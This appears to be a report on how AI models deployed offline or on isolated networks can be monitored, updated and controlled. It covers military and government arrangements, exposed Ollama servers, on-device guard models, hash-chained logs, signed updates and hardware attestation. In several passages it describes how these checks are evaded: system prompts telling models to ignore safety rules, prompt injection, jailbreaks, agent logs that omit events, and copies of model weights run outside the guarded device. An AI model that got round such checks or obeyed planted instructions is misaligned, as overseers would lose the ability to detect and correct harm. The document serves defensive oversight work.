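Apple relies partly on voluntary user feedback, which works best for failures that annoy the user, such as a wrong summary, an offensive reply or a refusal of a harmless request. It works badly when a model stops refusing harmful requests, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to complain. Complaints might even become rarer if a new build refused fewer harmful requests.

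Apple's engineers can also learn little about the cause from a single report. To find out whether compression was responsible, they would need the exact prompt, and the user may not want to share the conversation.

When Apple replaces a faulty model, an app that uses it gets the new version, so the developer should retest the app even if its code hasn't changed.

### Isolated government networks

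Organisations can still monitor a model on a network isolated from the internet. People on such a network usually send their prompts to a shared server, which can record the user, time, prompt and reply. Staff inside the network can then read a sample of the exchanges, or the ones an automatic filter has flagged.

Random sampling will miss most rare failures. If 10,000 people each send ten prompts a day, the server handles 100,000 exchanges. Reading 1% of them at a minute each takes almost 17 hours, about a day's work for two reviewers. If one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, the model produces ten such replies a day, but the reviewers see one every ten days on average. A filter that picks out suspicious exchanges would help if it can detect the kind of failure that occurs.

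Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that Microsoft had put a GPT-4 model on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory use the service, which went live in May 2024, before the agencies had tested and accredited it.

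Microsoft kept the model static, so it could read files but could not learn from them or from users' questions. This stops one person's secrets from entering the weights and reaching someone else. It also keeps the model in use the same as the one the agencies tested, though any flaw remains until someone replaces the model. Manson does not say who, if anyone, reviewed the replies.

By 2026 several companies were selling software that connects commercial models to secret documents. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, explains how it works, using an analyst who covers Iraq:

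1. The analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf.
2. The software searches a library that contains only documents the analyst is cleared to read.
3. It passes the relevant passages to a language model on a secure server, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from those passages, and its weights do not change.

If the analyst asks about secret agents in China, the model cannot reveal the secret, because the library holds no such documents and the model has never been given any. This is true even if compression has removed all of the model's refusals. Controlling what the model can read therefore protects such secrets much more reliably than training it to decline, but it does not address dangerous knowledge the model learned in its original training.

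These systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session so that the model doesn't keep or train on classified material. Erasure makes it harder to investigate a bad answer later, unless the agency keeps a separate log. German does not say whether agencies keep one. Anyone reviewing a classified log would need clearance for the documents quoted in it, so an agency can't simply send its logs to the model's developer. Some agencies hire outside companies such as Arize AI to test the software and look for errors. The Pentagon declined to answer questions about the architecture of its own AI platform.

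### A British department's own servers

The UK Department for Business and Trade has been more open about its arrangements. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the department runs open models for tasks such as sorting consultation responses and extracting data from long documents. The models run in a private section of Amazon's cloud, isolated from the public internet, and only authorised users can reach them. This isolates the models less than a physically separate network would.

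The department monitors usage patterns, mainly to handle requests more efficiently. An isolated service can therefore record what its users do, but Lambert does not mention any review of the outputs or how users should report harmful or false ones.

The first trial had no critical issues, but with only 15 users, this is weak evidence of safety. If the 15 were a random sample of future users, the result would be compatible with up to 18% of users having a critical issue (the upper end of a 95% interval).

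### Whose view counts as a risk?

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped models on behalf of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. One danger they list is that a cloud provider can see all of its clients' queries. That access also lets the provider detect misuse, so an organisation that moves to an isolated network for secrecy must do that monitoring itself or go without it.

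They also mention hidden biases and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. An air gap does not change the weights, so a biased model stays biased. Planted text can still arrive in a document, like the false update in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's experiment.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

A developer can stay involved in a classified deployment. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments. OpenAI runs the safety software, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

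OpenAI therefore keeps several powers that a developer loses when a model runs offline. It has not published how many exchanges its cleared staff can see, who decides what to do about a flagged exchange, or how quickly a fix reaches the classified system.

Under this agreement, OpenAI does not supply models for edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone or a laptop). It argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would have to run the model on the device. The argument is strongest for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. A weapon with a good connection could in principle send images to a cloud model and receive instructions back, so the classifiers and the contract still matter.

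The published contract language on autonomous weapons is narrower than OpenAI's stated policy. The company says it does not allow its models to be used for "directing autonomous weapons". The contract bars the models from independently directing them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's weapons policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but allows autonomous weapons, most of them only after senior review. The contract may therefore permit some uses that OpenAI's policy forbids.

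OpenAI also says that the contract holds the department to today's weapons and surveillance rules even if they change. The extract it published cites the department's weapons directive by date in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to department policy without a date. Outsiders therefore can't confirm from the extract that this clause would keep today's requirements if the policy changed.

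### Who can switch off a military model?

A developer's power to update or withdraw a model is a safeguard if the model is dangerous, but it also means a supplier could disable a tool that soldiers depend on in the middle of an operation. This conflict became public in early 2026. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the defence secretary ordered in January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

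The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June, orders national security agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on. It also bars companies from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Under the memo, a developer can supply fixes if the government approves them, but it can't update the model silently and immediately, as it could with a hosted service. If a developer discovers a prompt that defeats its model's refusals, the military version may stay vulnerable until an official approves the fix. But the approval step also lets the agency test a new build before it replaces one that works.

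The memo's effect on the older OpenAI agreement is less clear. A classifier update that blocks more requests could count as degrading or materially modifying the system, and a supplier that ends its contract might be preventing the system's use, but neither document settles these questions.

When the developer has less control, more depends on the government's own monitoring. The White House memo requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. The memo also defines "AI incident response", but the term appears nowhere else in its public text. The definition covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data. It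 would not clearly cover a model that became more likely to answer dangerous requests but did its other work just as well. A classified annex may add requirements that the public can't see.

The memo also tells agencies to adopt the newest models quickly, from several suppliers. Frequent replacement shortens the time a known flaw stays in use, but every new model and every compressed build of it needs its own test.

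### What a weapon may do when its link fails

The most detailed public rules for AI in the field are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as an armed drone that attacks only targets a person has selected. Engineers had to design these weapons not to select and attack new targets on their own if communications were degraded or lost.

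Suppose an operator sends such a drone to destroy a particular radar, and the enemy then jams the radio link. The drone could continue to that radar, but it could not switch to a second radar it detected on the way, because no authorised person had selected that one.

This sentence does not appear in the version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). That version mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) notes was already in the 2012 directive. The rule on lost communications therefore comes from a cancelled text and is no longer current policy.

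The 2023 directive keeps much of the 2012 rule's effect through its definitions. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to choose a new radar when its link fails would therefore have an autonomous mode, and would usually need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon that did not meet the 2012 rule could also go to senior review.

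The newer directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator. If its link to the operator is down, it must end the attack.

The gap is larger for weapons that an operator supervises without selecting each target. The 2012 directive exempted such weapons from senior review if they defended a crewed base or vehicle. In 2023 the department extended the exemption to weapons defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels, as long as the weapons attack only equipment. When a weapon defends an uncrewed ship, its supervisor may depend entirely on a radio link. The directive requires supervised weapons to be designed so that operators can intervene, but it doesn't specify what a weapon should do when the link is lost. Designers have to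 decide that under the general duty to reduce the probability and consequences of failure.

### Testing, correction and reporting for weapons

The 2023 directive says more about correcting a fielded system than the EU and Californian laws say about compressed models:

- Before a new autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters use, the officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
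- A monitoring regime must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could contribute to a failure.
- After initial operational testing, any further change must go through appropriate tests to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features.
- Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions.

The directive requires realistic tests of the whole weapon, which should include whatever build of the model runs inside it, though it does not mention quantization or pruning. If a contractor later compressed the model to fit a smaller chip, the changed system would need further testing. A substantial change to the algorithms can also require a new senior review.

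The directive requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI is robust and that its algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific tests for it. However, the directive sets no pass mark, number of trials or set of prompts, so the quality of the testing depends on the people who plan it.

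Those people may be in short supply. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. As of February 2026, the office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. This shortage makes close supervision of many new systems less plausible, though it does not show that any particular weapon escaped review, since other offices share the work.

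The directive requires the department to collect data on weapons after they enter use but doesn't require it to publish failures, so outsiders can't tell how often field systems malfunction or whether a lost connection contributed.

It also applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a language model that translates documents on a soldier's laptop or helps an unarmed robot navigate. Such models are more likely than a weapon's targeting software to be compressed chat models of the kind that researchers have audited for refusals. The general requirements in the June memo cover them, but the Pentagon has published no comparable rules on what they should log, how soldiers should report a bad answer, or who tests each build.

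The June memo required the department to update the directive by early September and review it every year after that. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest the department has published. The update could restore an explicit rule on lost communications, or give commanders more freedom when a link fails.

### Open models on private machines

Individuals and companies that host open models themselves supervise them much less. Many use Ollama, which by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting lets it accept requests from other computers, and if the owner adds no login or firewall, anyone on the internet can use the model.

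SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that its security researchers and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Although these machines are online, they count as offline deployments because the models' developers can't monitor or change them.

The headline figure overstates how many machines were open at any one time:

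| Group of machines | Share of machines (%) | Approximate number | Share of all sightings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen once | 36 | 63,000 | Under 1 |
| Seen 2–100 times | 51 | 89,000 | About 23 |
| Seen more than 100 times | 13 | 23,000 | About 76 |

The 23,000 machines in the last row appeared an average of about 240 times each. They are a more useful measure of what an attacker could rely on. About 5,000 of them were very capable and were available 87% of the time. Some of the machines seen only once may have been short experiments, or home computers whose internet address had changed. The scan also missed every model that accepts requests only from its own computer or sits behind a firewall, so the survey doesn't measure how many people run local models in total.

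The researchers found the Q4_K_M format on 48% of the machines, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all the quantizations they saw. In the audits by Kadadekar and Kaya, Q4_K_M changed refusals very little, so lost refusals from compression are probably not the main danger on these machines. However, the evidence doesn't cover all of them, because the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters and most of the builds in those audits were smaller.

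The popularity of one format also means that many machines could share a weakness. The three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. If someone found a prompt that reliably bypassed the safeguards in the Q4_K_M build of a popular Llama model, it might work on thousands of machines.

### How much harm have open servers done?

SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with system prompts instructing the model to ignore its safety rules. This count is a minimum because the researchers could read only exposed prompts, and someone who has downloaded a model with its refusals already removed doesn't need such a prompt.

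More than 48% of the machines offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. The researchers consider tool calling the most serious risk when a machine also lacks a login. An outsider might ask the model to list configuration files or summarise a company's private plans, and it could comply without detecting that the request came from an outsider. Refusal training gives little protection because the request sounds harmless, but a login would block it.

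Attackers could also use the machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Traffic from a home connection looks like ordinary household traffic, which helps it get past filters. SentinelLABS presents these as risks and does not document a specific attack. Censys' *Ollama Drama* refers to anecdotal cases of misuse. The survey is therefore good evidence that the machines are exposed, but weak evidence that this has caused harm. Local misuse may be rare, or common but seldom recorded, since a machine without logs leaves little for an investigator to find.

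If someone traces an attack to one of these machines and it is a rented server, the cloud company can shut it down. For a computer in someone's home, there may be no company with the power to act. The researchers could not classify the network of 16–19% of the machines, depending on the method, and they describe nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The owner is probably unknown for a much larger share, because knowing that a machine uses a home internet provider does not reveal who runs it.

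Organisations can supervise models they host themselves. The British trade department runs open models, but it restricts who can use them and monitors their use. A small company could do much the same by requiring a login, keeping the server off the public internet, recording requests and naming someone to receive complaints. SentinelLABS recommends that owners apply the same authentication, monitoring and network controls as they would to any other system outsiders can reach. Owners can take these steps without the model developer's help, but nobody can make an anonymous owner take them.

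## Which safeguards can work without a connection?

Some safeguards can run entirely on an offline device, while others only take effect when it reconnects. Both kinds work best against accidents, ordinary misuse and tampering by outsiders. An owner with an unprotected copy of the weights can avoid nearly all of these safeguards by running the model on another computer.

| Safeguard | What it replaces | Who can defeat it | Stage |
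|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model on the device | The provider's live classifiers | Users with a good jailbreak, or anyone who can change the app | One downloadable model from Meta, several research prototypes |
| Tamper-evident log | Usage monitoring, with a delay | Anyone who can keep events out of the log | Methods in use elsewhere, prototypes for AI agents |
| Signed update | The provider's control of its own servers | Anyone with the signing key, or an owner who never installs it | In wide use |
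| Expiring licence | The power to suspend or withdraw | An owner with an unprotected copy of the weights | Proposals for AI chips |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's knowledge of what is running | An owner with other hardware, or someone who breaks the secure hardware | In use on phones and in clouds, prototypes for local language models |

### Screening prompts on the device

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 15 million parameters to decide whether a chat model should answer a prompt. The app blocks any prompt the classifier rejects. Because the classifier is separate from the chat model, it still works if compression has removed the model's refusals, or if someone has prepared the model to misbehave once quantized.

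The researchers tested the filter with seven quantized models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Phi and Llama 3.2. They used 170 harmful requests, in plain form and in two kinds of jailbreak. On average, the filter cut unsafe replies by at least 87%. It took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on three Android phones, but the researchers did not report its power use.

Without the filter, three of the seven models answered more than 80% of the requests, even when the requests were in plain form. Nakka and colleagues present this as a risk of quantization, but they did not run the 16-bit originals, which may have been just as compliant.

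The evidence on false alarms is weaker. ChatGPT wrote all the prompts in the filter's own dataset, and the filter blocked at most 2.9% of the harmless ones. The 170 outside requests were all harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% on them.

*MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of examples instead. A model with 0.3 billion parameters turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers, which the software uses to find the most similar harmful and harmless examples in several collections. A small network then uses the matches to decide whether to block the prompt.

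They also measured how quantization to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations affects safety at two model sizes. On AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 28.1% to 32.5% for Llama-2-7B and fell from 9.0% to 8.3% for Llama-2-13B. On a second set of requests, the smaller model's rate rose by 3 points and the larger model's fell by 2. These results fit the idea that larger models lose less safety, but they cover only two models from one old family, and the larger one was safer before quantization. The paper is also inconsistent, since one passage gives 28.1% as the smaller model's rate after quantization.

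With MOMAT, attack success fell to zero for both the quantized Llama-2-7B and a quantized Mistral-7B, which had complied with about 68% of harmful requests without it. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at 13–17%. These results may be too favourable because the researchers chose test categories that matched the subjects in the library, so unfamiliar kinds of attack might succeed more often.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, searching 162,000 stored examples took about 150 milliseconds and an estimated 0.8 joules per prompt. Those figures exclude the step that turns the prompt into numbers. The examples take up about 660 MB at the precision used in the test. The paper's headline speed-up of more than four million times comes from a simulated chip that searches inside its own memory.

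Both filters read only the prompt, so they could miss a dangerous reply to a harmless-looking request, or a stereotype that a compressed model adds when it continues an article.

### Does a compressed guard stay accurate?

Meta's Llama Guard reads replies as well as prompts. To fit it on phones, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024) shrank it from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They removed a quarter of its layers and some of its neurons, then trained it with simulated 4-bit rounding, using an 8-billion-parameter guard as its teacher. They also cut the output layer from 128,000 possible tokens to 20, because a guard only has to write "safe" or "unsafe" and a category number.

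The table shows results on Meta's internal test. F1 combines the share of harmful content the guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Language | F1, uncompressed | F1, compressed | False alarms, uncompressed (%) | False alarms, compressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
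| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8 | 10.4 |

The compressed guard was slightly better in English, but a developer who tested only English would miss the rise in false alarms in other languages. According to the paper's introduction, the guard had better F1 scores and fewer false alarms in five of the eight other languages. But the paper's figures show that false alarms rose in six of the eight and stayed the same in the other two. Meta also retrained the guard with a teacher model, so the English result doesn't show that rounding a guard's weights without retraining would be safe.

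When harmful prompts are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the guard catches nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, it also flags about 839 harmless prompts, so about 99% of its flags are wrong. An app that blocked every flagged prompt would annoy its users, and some would look for a version without the guard.

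Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, provide newer evidence from a different task. Their guard watches an AI agent that operates a phone and decides whether to block each tap before it happens, for example when a misleading advertisement has led the agent to send money to the wrong person. They tested a 2-billion-parameter version at three precisions:

| Precision | Violations let through (%) | Harmless tasks interrupted (%) |
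|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| 8-bit | 18.3 | 11.0 |
| 4-bit | 22.1 | 10.5 |

The guard both recognised and blocked 71.4% of violations at 16 bits and 71.0% at 4 bits. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 16-bit version ran in vLLM and the others in llama.cpp. A variant trained to give shorter reasons let through 17.9% of violations at 16 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits. On a phone chip, its 4-bit build took a median of 4.7 seconds per action and used 3.67 GiB of memory, which is a lot for a phone that also has to run the agent.

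The guard's small size seems to weaken it more than rounding does. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the cloud, let through only 3.4% of violations and took 5.1 seconds. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar gap in screening for prompt injection. At the default setting, a model with 0.8 billion parameters caught 11% of attacks, while one with 27 billion caught 96%. But training matters too, since a model with only 0.4 billion parameters caught 61%.

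*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) adds that smaller guards' safety scores change more when someone rewords a reply. However, a guard may not need to write out its reasoning. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 0.4-billion-parameter guard that gives only a label, and found that adding reasoning did not make guards more accurate on public tests. Leaving it out reduced computation about 100-fold.

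### Logs that reviewers read later

A device can record what its model does and let reviewers read the log after it reconnects. The reviewers need to know that nobody has edited the log in the meantime. *Mandato* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, links the records with a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H computes the new hash. If someone edits record 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

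Someone who controls the device could edit record 40 and recompute the later hashes. An online system prevents this by regularly sending its latest hash to someone else, which an offline device can't do. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes an older method by Schneier and Kelsey that protects the entries made before a break-in. The device changes its secret key as it logs and erases the old keys, so an intruder who takes over on day 20 can't secretly alter the entries from the first 19 days.

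A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an agent whose signed log passes every check and lists three emails, although the mail gateway delivered four. In an experiment Zhao cites, a hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all of them. An offline device therefore needs a second recorder that the model's software can't control, such as a robot's motor controller.

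Logs can also harm the people they record. A list of flagged prompts may contain a user's most private questions, and many of the flags will be false alarms. *Mandato* can store a hash in place of a sensitive value, so a reviewer can verify the value if someone reveals it later. For short values such as names, the device should add random data before hashing, or an outsider could guess the name and compare hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of its log and can disclose them one event at a time.

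The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their use. But, as Zhao points out, the law does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

### Signed updates and rollback

A device can check an update without contacting the developer. The developer signs the new build's hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a public key it already holds. Someone can then bring the file on a memory stick, and the check will fail if anybody has changed a single weight. However, a signature only shows who approved the file, and the false document update in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's experiment had a valid signature.

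If build 13 fails a refusal test, the device should be able to roll back to build 12. But if build 12 has a known weakness, an attacker may want to reinstall it, and its signature is still valid. Rollback protection stops this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in secure memory. The developer could leave that number at 12 during a short trial of build 13, then raise it to 13. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes firmware verification and rollback protection as relatively common features of AI chips.

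### Licences that expire

An owner can refuse to install an update. A licence that expires would give the owner a reason to reconnect, because the system would stop working without a new one.

Existing proposals mainly aim to control large AI chips, not phones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting people renew licences by hand, which would suit an air-gapped network. The paper predicts that manufacturers would need a legal or treaty requirement to build the mechanism in.

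A developer could adapt this idea by encrypting a model's weights and having secure hardware release the key only while the licence is valid. A licence that counts computation doesn't rely on the device's clock, which the owner might set back, but its expiry date depends on use. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, so a licence for 10¹⁶ operations covers about 1.7 million tokens. A clinic that uses 50,000 tokens a day would use up the licence in about 33 days. If a disaster tripled the clinic's workload, the licence would last about 11 days and might run out while the network was down.

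A grace period would reduce this danger, but it would also give anyone misusing the model more time. The White House memo directs agencies to prevent suppliers from having this power over US national security systems, so an agency would have to issue its own licences for them.

### Proving which model is running

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the operating system can't read or change. Phones already use enclaves for biometric checks and cryptographic keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. An enclave can also support remote attestation, which gives an outsider evidence of what software a device is running. The outsider sends a random number, and the secure hardware signs it together with a hash of the software. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

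*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) considers attestation most useful when a device must prove that it is in an approved state before it receives a model or the key to decrypt it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is harmless. A build that no longer refuses harmful requests will still pass if its hash is on the approved list, so the developer should list only builds that have passed a safety test.

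Attestation also shows only what is installed on the device, not what it later computes. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a stronger method, proof of execution, in which the secure hardware monitors a program and certifies that it ran without tampering.

Language models are too large for most enclaves, which on typical mobile chips have only 10–32 MB of secure memory. The prototype in *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) runs the model outside the enclave and repeatedly checks a few random layers for a hidden watermark. If a check fails, the device resets. For 4-bit models, the prototype added 9.3% to the time per token and 7.3% to the energy. Running the whole model inside the enclave added 473% to the time.

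The chance that a tampered model escapes detection is

P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ

where M is the number of layers, t is the number tampered with, k is the number checked each time, r is the number of checks, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If someone changes four of 36 layers and the enclave checks four, one check misses the change 61% of the time. Ten checks, one every 100 tokens, all miss it only 0.7% of the time. But after 300 tokens the chance is still 23%, and a dangerous answer may be shorter than that.

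The prototype is meant to stop resellers from replacing a manufacturer's model. It relies on a trustworthy operating system, so it offers much less protection against an owner who controls that system.

### One 30-day cycle

Suppose a surveyor takes a tablet to a region with no network for 30 days. The mechanisms could work together like this:

1. Before the trip, the tablet proves that it has build 12, whose hash appears in the developer's test report. The server sends the decryption key and a licence with two weeks to spare, and stores the latest hash from the log.
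2. During the trip, the guard model screens prompts and replies. For each flagged event, the tablet records the time, the build's hash, the guard's verdict and a hash of the text, then adds the record to the chain. A separate counter in the secure hardware records how often the model starts.
3. On day 30, the tablet reconnects. The server sends a new random number, and the secure hardware's signed answer shows which build is installed now. Evidence of which build ran earlier has to come from a record that the secure hardware made each time the model started.
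4. The tablet uploads only the records that the surveyor agreed to share, such as the counts and the guard's verdicts. The full text stays encrypted on the tablet.
5. The server checks the chain against the hash from day 0 and compares the log with the counter. If the counter shows 412 starts and the log shows 409, reviewers know that three are missing, but not what happened in them.
6. The server sends build 13 and a new licence. The tablet checks the signature and version number, runs a short refusal test, and keeps build 12 until the trial ends.

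If the model gave dangerous instructions on day 3, the reviewers would find out almost four weeks later, too late to intervene, and only if the guard had flagged the reply or the surveyor had reported it.

The cycle also covers only the tablet. If its owner ran an unencrypted copy of the weights on a laptop, the tablet's reports would still show no problems. Encryption makes a private model harder to copy. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a watermark can identify the device that leaked a model, but it can't stop someone from using the stolen copy in private.
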